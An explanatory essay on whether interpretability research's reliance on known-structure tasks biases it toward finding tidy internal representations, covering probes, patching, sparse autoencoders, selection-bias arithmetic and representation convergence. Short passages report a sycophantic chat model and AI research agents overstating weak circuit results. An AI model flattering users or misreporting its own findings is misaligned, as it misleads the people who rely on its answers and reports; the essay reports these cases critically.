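# Does studying tasks with known structure bias interpretability toward finding tidy representations?

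## How researchers read a network's internals, and why they choose tasks they understand

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody can tell what those numbers mean just by looking at them. Much of what researchers believe about how networks work inside comes from tasks the researchers already understood, such as playing a board game, adding numbers on a clock face, or answering questions about weekdays and cities. On these tasks, the networks' internal encodings have often looked strikingly neat. Researchers disagree about whether they are as neat on other tasks.

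### What activations are, and how they can encode something

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. Just as two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, five hundred numbers can specify a point in a five-hundred-dimensional space, which nobody can draw but which follows the same kind of geometry. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each word or word fragment has its own list, and each layer adds its results to that list. A researcher therefore has to choose which word and layer to examine.

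Looking at one number at a time rarely works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single unit that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This works fairly well if few concepts are active at once. So researchers look for patterns across the whole list of numbers.

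The simplest pattern is a direction, where the point moves along one fixed line in proportion to changes in the variable. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this to h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the list of activations, each φ is a fixed direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the current input. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), such a direction has a meaning because training has made the rest of the network use it in prediction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all do. The strong version has known counterexamples, including a small recurrent network that encoded word position in concentric shells.

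A variable can also lie along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, which a straight line would not, but it needs a second dimension. Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional encoding as genuine only if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Curves are also harder to read. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the direction that best tracks the variable rotates along the curve, so no single direction works for the whole curve.

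Finally, the pattern may be scattered, with neighboring values of the variable far apart or one value split across several patches, much as in a lookup table. All the information is there, but only a complicated rule can extract it.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a variable the researcher has chosen. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at one place, labels each record with the variable's correct value, then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant and, for a yes/no variable, predicts yes if the total is above zero. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own, so it can learn boundaries that bend.

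Take an invented network that reduces each of four sentences to two activations:

| Sentence | Activations (x₁, x₂) | Past tense? | Negated? | Exactly one of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sings | (1, 1) | no | no | no |
| She sang | (3, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| She does not sing | (1, 3) | no | yes | yes |
| She did not sing | (3, 3) | yes | yes | no |

A linear probe for tense can use the score x₁ − 2, which gives −1, +1, −1 and +1 down the table and is right every time. The last column is an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can get entirely right. Every linear probe has a score of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, so its scores for the two "yes" sentences add up to 4w₁ + 4w₂ + 2c, and so do its scores for the two "no" sentences. A correct probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or less, which is impossible because they are equal. A linear probe can get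 at most three of the four right, for instance by computing an "or" with the score x₁ + x₂ − 3. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* made the same point about real models, that about 75% accuracy on an exclusive-or requires only an "or".

A nonlinear probe can do this easily. One hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁. The probe replaces negative results with zero, adds the two and subtracts 1, giving scores of −1, +1, +1 and −1. But the probe has combined x₁ and x₂ itself, so its success doesn't show that the network combines them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from the activations, and they recommend the simplest probe that works.

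The choice of variable matters as much as the choice of probe. In the board game Othello, whether a disc is black or white is the exclusive-or of two other facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and which color that player has. Lee and colleagues report that the accuracy of linear probes on an Othello network rose from 62–75% to 99% when researchers relabeled the squares from "black or white" to "mine or yours".

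To train a probe, researchers must choose the variable in advance and have a rule that gives its value on every input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that probing finds only concepts researchers were already looking for. A perfect score shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

### Interventions

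To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and save the activations at a chosen place. Then they run it on a second input, replace the activations at that place with the saved ones, and let the computation continue. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched part carries something that distinguishes the prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In the four-sentence network, a researcher would move "She sings" from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and check whether the later layers now treat it as past tense and still as not negated.

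Other interventions erase information, as in amnesic probing, which removes from the activations whatever lies along a probe's direction. If performance then drops, the erased information probably mattered, though the erasure may have damaged other information too. If performance doesn't drop, the information may still matter, because the network may contain another copy of it.

To intervene on a model's activations, a researcher has to choose where to intervene and what value to substitute, and predict what should happen next. In distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of the activations carrying a given variable, the researcher expresses that prediction as a small causal model of the task. An optimizer then searches for a subspace whose replacement changes the answers as the causal model predicts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*,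 used this method on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When they copy the part of the activations carrying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should become December. Making that prediction requires knowing beforehand how months and offsets combine.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do without labels. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary D, weighted by z. Training minimizes

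‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the total amount of dictionary used, and λ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, a person or a language model inspects the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and proposes a name for it. One well-known entry, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing that entry's activation steers the model's text toward the bridge.

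This method still has presuppositions, because the researcher chooses the training text, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. The invented sentences show how the size of the dictionary can affect the result. If every point is measured from (1, 1), an autoencoder with two entries of length 1, one for past tense and one for negation, can rebuild all four points, and the penalty for "She did not sing" is 2 + 2 = 4. With a third entry of length 1 along the diagonal, the penalty for the same sentence falls to about 2.8. The larger dictionary will therefore tend to contain a separate entry for "negated past", even though the network has not changed.

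The training text also affects which entries an autoencoder learns. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on chat-formatted data had good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on ordinary pretraining text generally did not. Finding curves takes extra work because each entry is a single direction. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping entries that point in similar directions and examining each group as a whole.

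### Four ways to be tidy

A tidy representation, in the sense that matters here, has four properties:

1. It occupies few dimensions.
2. A simple probe can decode it.
3. It matches variables that people can name.
4. A short account covers how the network uses it.

These properties do not always occur together. The exclusive-or in the example lives in two dimensions and has a name, yet no linear probe can decode it. Easy decoding is a stricter requirement than it looks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing concepts as directions from reading them with a linear rule, and proves a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. A representation may also be simple and useful to the network but have no name. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts and note that most research concentrates on the ones people readily understand.

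The fourth property is the easiest to take for granted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units was, on its own, a state-of-the-art predictor of the reviewer's sentiment. The unit is a single dimension, is trivial to decode and has an obvious name, but later work questioned what it contributes to the network's predictions, with unclear results.

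Calendar arithmetic is a more instructive case. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use their circles to do it. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that the addition happens elsewhere. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in a base-10 number code, using 28 units that it also uses for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 into February. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because changing the circle where the model reads in the month would change the answer on either account, since the later arithmetic depends on the month. But a circular encoding doesn't imply circular arithmetic. The model's actual method is still quite short to state, though it differs from the one the geometry suggested.

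The weekdays sit in a ring in the model's activations, but the continuous curve joining them may be something researchers added. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) recommends steering models along such curves, on the view that the curve in the activations mirrors a curve in behavior. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the weekday circle at an early layer and saw behavior change in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The change was smoother close to the output. They also looked for inputs that fill the gaps between days, such as times of day, and found essentially none.

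### Why researchers pick tasks they understand

Every tool above works better when researchers can say beforehand what the network ought to represent. In a known-structure task, they can write down the relevant hidden variables or rules before looking inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because it has far too many possible move sequences to memorize, but a short program can compute the board position from any list of moves. The board position is a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the data without being written in it, and researchers can use the program's output as the ground truth for checking a probe.

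Researchers also choose these tasks because they can control the training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one of the four opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the possible games), and tested the network on games that weren't in its training data. Control also helps researchers check whether a network learned a structure or the data already contained it. Simple counts of which words occur together, for example, already hold a rough map of countries and capitals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally simple readout of the raw input fails. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) makes that comparison on artificial data with a known hierarchy of latent variables, and its probes had consistently lower error on the network's activations than on the raw input.

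Then there is cost. Small networks train quickly, so a researcher can repeat an experiment with many random starting points, and a language model's answers about months take seconds to grade. The usual choices are these:

- In board games, the network receives a list of moves and the latent variable is the position.
- In modular arithmetic, it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as a clock does with hours.
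- Calendar tasks ask a language model which day or month comes so many steps after another.
- Number tasks ask for ordinary sums, where the right answer and its digits are known.
- For maps and timelines, researchers look for the latitude and longitude of places, or the release dates of books.
- Color tasks compare a model's arrangement of color words with the way people perceive colors.
- Hidden Markov models emit symbols according to an unseen state, and probability theory gives the best possible guess about that state.
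- Simulated orbits supply the positions of planets, and Newton's law supplies the force behind them.
- Planted rules put the answer in by hand: *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow small decision trees over ten named fields, then tests whether interpretability methods can tell which fields matter.

Some of these networks are trained only on the task. Others are ordinary language models, and the researcher studies one well-structured part of what they know. How much researchers know in advance also varies. They can know the rules of a task without knowing the network's method. For example, a small transformer solved modular addition with a Fourier-based strategy that researchers understood only afterward. *Pando* likewise fixes which fields decide the answer but not how the model encodes the rule. Researchers know the mechanism as well only when they build the weights themselves,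 for instance by compiling a program into a network.

Sharkey and colleagues compare such networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology. Their ideal specimen is cheap, open, reproducible and representative of a broad range of systems, but the last requirement is in doubt. When researchers find a tidy representation in a known-structure task, the tidiness may be typical of trained networks, or it may come from the task they picked, from tools that needed the variables in advance, or from a habit of reporting the clean cases. The difference matters most in messy domains where nobody can list the right hidden variables beforehand, such as what a model represents about the quality of an argument or the intentions of the person it is talking to. The question is whether studying tasks with known structure biases interpretability toward finding tidy representations, and how many of its findings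 from those tasks would hold in messier domains.

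## The case that task choice makes representations look tidier than they are

In a 2023 interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, divided explaining a network into coming up with a hypothesis about what it computes and testing that hypothesis. He thought researchers were making progress on the testing, but coming up with hypotheses seemed to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs by itself. He said much of the field's progress had come from "very, very simple problems where the hypotheses are easy". Any programmer can think of a few ways to find the largest number in a list, but nobody can do the same for judging whether an essay is persuasive. Problems like the second are a large part of why people train neural networks.

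Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) described much of the field's progress as "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Casper worried that people who study only hand-picked tasks come to believe that networks generally do "program induction", meaning that they discover a compact program behind their data. A network can also interpolate, answering each new case the way it answers similar ones, and then there may be no compact program to find.

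Casper trained two small networks on secret labeling rules and invited anyone to work them out, to see what happens when researchers can't choose the task. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles, one of them with reservations. In the image puzzle, the rule gave the label 1 to pictures either very close to a target image or very far from it. The network had developed detectors and "anti-detectors" for the target, and Casper called this a clear win because the solution was coherent and easy to explain, even though nobody had selected the task for that. The other network classified pairs of numbers by a rule that mixed squares, square roots and a remainder, and it seemed to have learned mostly by interpolating. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could reproduce most of its answers with two directions in its activations joined by an "and". This description is low-dimensional and fairly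 short, but they couldn't recover Casper's rule from it and argued that doing so was not feasible.

Two toy networks are very weak evidence. Still, the number puzzle shows that a network can be trained on a task with a known rule, written in a dozen lines of code, and learn nothing that resembles that rule.

Others have since made similar criticisms. *TinySQL* (2025), a dataset of database queries for interpretability research, faults early studies for relying on highly specialized tasks that offered few natural ways to extend the work. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues observe that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They then apply the usual tools to the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browses live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. Of the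 model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list.

A linear probe could predict these invented actions before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would rank a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction fixed 85% of the errors and broke 7% of the valid actions, but much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The best of many attempts to adjust particular components fixed only 8.9% of the errors, and sparse autoencoders found no interpretable features behind them. So a simple probe could decode useful information, but Aghzal and colleagues could not give a short account of how the model goes wrong. This is one kind of failure in one fairly small model, and better tools might succeed.

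*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Christopher Potts, 2025) also criticizes relying on toy problems, but the complaint is about usefulness. Potts, a Stanford linguist and an enthusiast for interpretability, wants researchers to analyze "problems that really matter" instead of only demonstrating methods on toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply them. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which for a time became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behavior, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped anyone find or fix the problem. A toy problem can be useless without being misleading, so Potts could be right even if representations were just as tidy on other tasks.

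### The argument in premises

The claim about bias needs an argument of its own, and it has three premises:

1. Researchers choose tasks because they know the structure of those tasks.
2. Tasks with knowable structure produce tidy representations more often than other tasks do.
3. People treat results from these tasks as evidence about neural networks in general.

If all three are true, people's general picture of neural networks is too tidy.

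The premise that researchers choose tasks for their known structure is the easiest to check, since anyone can look at the tasks they have studied, and many say they chose them for that reason.

Most of the disagreement is about whether networks trained on tasks with knowable structure tend to form tidy representations. The argument that they do is that when a short program solves a task, training may find something like it, which can't happen when no short solution exists. Experiments that vary the data and the training bear directly on this, as do studies of language models trained on ordinary text, neuroscientists' recordings from animals doing simple tasks, and the hypothesis that conventional training gives networks "fractured" representations even when their outputs are right. Reanalyses of well-known cases such as the Othello network address a separate problem. If the representations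 there are messier than researchers first reported, the error was in the analysis, and choosing other tasks wouldn't fix it.

The argument that researchers generalize too freely applies to those who take tidy representations in known-structure tasks as evidence about other tasks, not to those who use such tasks only to test their tools. Researchers who do generalize have trouble correcting themselves, because the cases that might prove them wrong are in messy domains, where they have no ground truth to check against.

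### How much selection could matter

Messy cases can go unreported for three reasons. A researcher may never pick the task (the task filter). They may try several layers, probes and metrics, keep whichever gives a clear answer, and give up if none does (the analysis filter). Or a finished study with disappointing results may never be published (the publication filter). Only the task filter involves known structure. The other two would distort the evidence even if researchers chose tasks at random.

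Let q be the share of all tasks on which networks form tidy representations. Let s₁ be the probability that a tidy case passes all three filters and ends up in a report, and s₀ the same probability for a messy case. Then

tidy share of reports = q·s₁ / (q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀).

Suppose that q = 0.2, s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 0.05. Out of 1,000 tasks, 200 produce tidy representations, and 100 of those lead to a report. The other 800 produce messy ones, and 40 of those lead to a report. Readers see 140 reports, of which 100, or 71%, describe tidy representations, even though only 20% of the tasks produce them. If s₁ = s₀, the formula reduces to q and the bias disappears, however few cases researchers report.

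The odds that a report is tidy equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates, s₁/s₀. In the example, true odds of 1 to 4 become reported odds of 10 to 4. The table gives the tidy share of reports for other values.

| True tidy share (q) | s₁/s₀ = 1 | s₁/s₀ = 2 | s₁/s₀ = 10 | s₁/s₀ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
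| 80% | 80% | 89% | 98% | 99% |

If half of all tasks were tidy and tidy tasks were 10 times as likely to be reported as untidy ones, about 90% of reports would be tidy. The same would be true if 80% of tasks were tidy and tidy tasks were only twice as likely to be reported. Readers therefore can't work out how tidy networks are by counting tidy papers without some idea of this ratio.

A ratio as large as 10 can come from fairly mild preferences, without anyone hiding anything. If researchers are 2.5 times as likely to pick a task when it is tidy, twice as likely to get a presentable result from it, and twice as likely to publish that result, the ratio is 2.5 × 2 × 2 = 10.

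The formula also assumes that researchers describe every case correctly. If they mistake a quarter of the messy cases they report for tidy ones, the tidy share in the first example rises from 71% to 79%. Even if tidy and messy cases were equally likely to be reported (s₁ = s₀), this error would lead readers to see 40% tidy cases instead of 20%.

The value of q also depends on what one counts as a task. Nobody has a list of all tasks, and one could count the prompts people give to chatbots, the skills a language model has, or the problems that companies train networks to solve. The arithmetic shows that selection could explain a tidy literature, but whether it does depends on numbers that the arithmetic doesn't provide.

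### Which tasks researchers have studied

The most convenient list comes from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an AI system that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code, and tried it on 30 projects. For ten of these, an AI agent had to replicate well-established results, each with a documented circuit, meaning a set of network parts that together produce some behavior:

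- Indirect objects: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should say "Mary".
- Acronyms: "Chief Executive Officer" should give "CEO".
- Greater-than: a war that began in 1732 should end in a later year.
- Docstrings: the model fills in the names of a Python function's arguments in its written description.
- Pronouns: the model chooses "he" or "she" to fit a person mentioned earlier.
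- Copy suppression: part of the network makes it less likely to repeat an earlier word.
- Induction: having seen A followed by B, the model predicts B the next time it sees A.
- Modular addition.
- Balanced brackets: the model judges whether every bracket has a partner.
- Maximum of a list.

A programmer could write the rule for eight of these in a few lines. The exceptions are pronouns, where the expected answer can depend on a stereotype about nurses, and copy suppression, which is not really a task but a behavior of one part of a network. Bai and colleagues compared the whole set with ten open-ended questions that had no established circuit, including how a model represents sarcasm, whether it separates moral wrongness from bad outcomes, and how it recognizes that a question has no answer. Critics would predict this contrast, although some of the open-ended questions also concern tasks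 with checkable answers, such as correcting typos or producing exactly n items.

The list is limited as evidence about the whole field because Bai and colleagues picked the replication tasks from ones that somebody had already explained, which makes it a sample of successes. Their remaining ten projects are published work by human researchers and are more varied. Some study chess and vector arithmetic, but others study how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, or signs that a model is making things up when it answers financial questions.

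The same few tasks recur in other sources. Barez and colleagues' history of the field moves from induction to indirect objects to modular arithmetic and integer addition. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) still tests its methods on indirect objects, greater-than, acronyms and docstrings, along with networks compiled from known programs. Newcomers train on similar material. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are monthly exercises on small networks, with tasks such as finding the maximum of a list or counting its distinct symbols.

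Some researchers have tried not to rely only on familiar tasks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has four tasks. It includes indirect objects and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and multiple-choice questions and a set of science questions because researchers had not. According to a footnote, studying the same tasks can lead people to tune their methods to a narrow range of inputs.

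The benchmark also selects tasks in a less obvious way, because *MIB* advises that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyzes how. This is sensible, since there is little point in looking for a mechanism that doesn't work, but it leaves out tasks on which models are mediocre. On those tasks, a model may be more likely to use a bag of heuristics, many partly reliable rules that together determine the answer, than a compact algorithm.

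Working out how much of the field studies tasks with known structure would mean recording the task in each of a large sample of papers. Two recent surveys classify papers, but neither does so by task. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, record each paper's model architecture, technique, model size and whether its code is public. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sorts papers by the part of the network they study and by how they find and change it. There is good evidence that the best-known successes come mostly from tasks with known structure, but not for any particular percentage of the field as a whole.

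### Which analyses they run

Stopping an analysis early can make a result look cleaner than it is. A common way to check a circuit is to knock it out and compare the damage with that from knocking out a random set of parts of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran this check across several tasks and models and found that knocking out the circuits did more damage. But it also found that knocking out one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as knocking out the unrelated task's own circuit did, so the parts were important but not very specific to their task.

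Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recurred across examples. A researcher who looked only at large components on a single task would have found a tidy result.

Bai and colleagues found that none of the 20 projects by AI agents gave adequate measures of uncertainty for their main results, and 40% of the human projects didn't either. One agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit for indirect objects, although the circuit on its own scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Another claimed to have found the circuit for unanswerable questions, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. These examples don't show how often human researchers make such mistakes, because they come from AI agents, and Bai and colleagues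 suspect that the agent in the indirect-object case had memorized the published answer. Unexplained choices don't always make the result look better. In the acronym task, the agent scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without explanation, and the full set gave a better score, 0.72 instead of 0.66.

Methods that favor simple features over complex ones may give even a careful researcher a skewed picture. Lampinen and colleagues have described this bias as a possible "streetlight effect" of its own.

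### What goes unpublished

The evidence that failures go unpublished is strong for science in general, decent for machine learning, and sparse for interpretability. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning should welcome negative results, describes the field as publishing positive ones almost exclusively. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives the usual reasons: reviewers reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them.

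*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) says that 96% of ordinary psychology papers report positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the results are known. Under the selection formula, odds of 44 to 56 become odds of 96 to 4 if positive results are about 30 times as likely as negative ones to be published. With that rough ratio and q = 0.2, 88% of reports would be tidy.

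But 30 is probably too high for the publication filter alone. Researchers who write registered reports also commit to their analyses in advance, so the comparison includes the effect of the analysis filter, and they may be testing riskier ideas. The paper's machine learning figures cover 82 papers that used machine learning to simulate fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of the papers making that claim used weak versions of those methods for comparison.

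*Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses the term "null result gap" for the difference between the success rate in published work and the true rate. In the example with q = 0.2 and a ratio of 10, the gap is 51 percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured it for interpretability, because that would require a record of abandoned projects. Some disappointing results are published, such as Aghzal and colleagues' study of web browsing, and Anthropic has reported how often one of its own methods gives a satisfying explanation. So s₀ isn't zero, but it could be half of s₁ or a thirtieth of it.

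Casper's puzzles give a few examples of the missing cases. Several other people tried one or both puzzles, got stuck, and wrote to Casper about it. If they had chosen their own tasks, probably nobody would have heard about those attempts. But at least one of the two networks had a clean explanation, so some abandoned projects would involve tidy networks that nobody had managed to explain.

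## The case that tidy findings are real, and the case that known tasks only test tools

Nobody knows how the abandoned projects would have turned out, so there are two possible replies to the critics. One is that the record would still look tidy if it included those projects, because a network that handles new cases well must have found compact structure, and simple tasks only make that structure easier to recognize. The other is that researchers use board games and clock arithmetic to check whether their tools can find structure that is already known, and never meant these tasks as a sample of what networks do.

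According to the first reply, tasks with knowable structure are not special, while according to the second, results on them shouldn't be treated as evidence about networks in general. It is hard to use one result both to validate a tool and to show what a network represents. For example, a researcher who trusts a probe because it found the board position can't also cite that probe as independent evidence that the network represented the position.

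### Why training might favor compact structure

On a clock with 113 hours, there are 12,769 ways to add two hours. A network that sees 30% of these sums during training, about 3,800, can memorize their answers, but that doesn't help with sums it hasn't seen. If it also gets the other 8,900 or so right, it must be using a pattern the sums share, which takes far less space to write down than the full table.

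Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this argument in general terms, not just for clocks, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the world follows regular patterns, training data inherits them, and a network succeeds on new data to the extent that it has learned them. On this view, a network that generalizes contains an explanation of its own behavior, which researchers can extract rather than invent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorize answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

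If this is right, a simple task differs from a hard one mainly in how easily people recognize the structure, and the circle in a calendar task is a plain instance of something that happens everywhere. (Symmetry in the data offers a narrower explanation of the circle, which wouldn't cover tasks without the symmetry.)

But a compact representation isn't necessarily tidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to read, to show that an explanation has to do more than compress. To conclude that people can understand the structure a network has found, they need a further assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behavior of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most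 of it. The principle fails if networks rely heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which people couldn't understand through any translation or teaching.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that this principle is true. They think interpretability needs at least the weak form to succeed, but that need is not evidence for the principle. They also leave the definition of "of a suitable kind" to later work. Even the strong form would not imply that representations are tidy, because something that people could understand after years of study with the help of computers might still have thousands of dimensions and no short description.

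### Universality, and a test of it across random seeds

If separately trained networks kept developing the same internal structure, that would be some evidence that the structure comes from the problem rather than from the accidents of one network. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who then worked mainly on image classifiers, proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as universality. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes them on its implications for research. If the strongest version were true, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If the claim were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for possibilities between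 these two.

Trott tested a modest version on language models by looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token (roughly, the previous word). Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let each token draw information from other tokens. Trott used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine networks trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, for a total of 36. Trott ran sentences from ten stories through 16 snapshots of each network saved during training.

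A head's score for a sentence was

R = (A₂ + A₃ + … + Aₙ) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens and Aᵢ is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

Strong previous-token heads appeared at about the same time in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens of text. A single curve of score against training time accounted for 95% of the variation, though the larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' position was less regular. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their position varied even more between sizes.

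This is good evidence that training pushes these networks toward the same behavior on a similar schedule. However, Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He also chose a simple, obviously useful behavior because generalization should be easiest to find there. More importantly for the dispute over task choice, all 36 networks learned the same task from the same text, so the study tests whether a finding carries over from one model to another. It doesn't test whether findings carry over from one task to another, which is what a defender of toy tasks needs to show.

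### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder version of the claim, which applies across tasks. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learned from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The more capable language models tended to have more neighbors in common with the vision models.

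Several 2026 papers reexamined this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that large models can look alike by accident. Wide layers raise some similarity scores even between unrelated representations, and deep models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling which picture went with which caption, repeating the search, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

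The correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbors. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the whole arrangement.

Shared neighbors may be weaker evidence than they sound. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may match one car to another because the collection has no closer match. With millions, the vision model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. On the original 1,024 pairs, the vision and language models shared about 1.4 of their ten nearest neighbors on average. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.08. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language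 models, still shared between 3.5 and 6.2 of ten.

When Koepke and colleagues set the neighborhoods to always cover 1% of the collection, however large it grew, agreement between vision and language models held steady. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reached a different conclusion about what converges. They joined all the items with the shortest possible network of links and checked whether the links were the same for two models. Agreement on the links increased with model capability, even though this is a measure of the whole arrangement. But that trend weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

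Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models share join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure largely repeats the old one. They also argue that the correction for searching over layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They think these papers disagree largely because their tests differ in strength, and the same two models can pass a weak test and fail a strong one.

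*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a score for how well vision models agree about a single image, and uses it to select images that raise or lower the agreement between vision models and language models. Researchers who study convergence therefore also face a small version of the problem with known-structure tasks, because their choice of images affects how much order they find.

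Even complete convergence would not settle whether representations are tidy. Two networks can agree on every neighbor while both use hundreds of dimensions that nobody can name. A result from Koepke and colleagues suggests that looking for what networks share could make them seem simpler. They correlated the distances between images in a vision model with the distances between the corresponding captions in a language model. The correlation peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest dimensions of each representation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed about the fine detail, so the remaining dimensions were not noise. A researcher who kept only the common part would therefore have a representation with far fewer dimensions than either network's.

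### Harder tasks may leave fewer solutions

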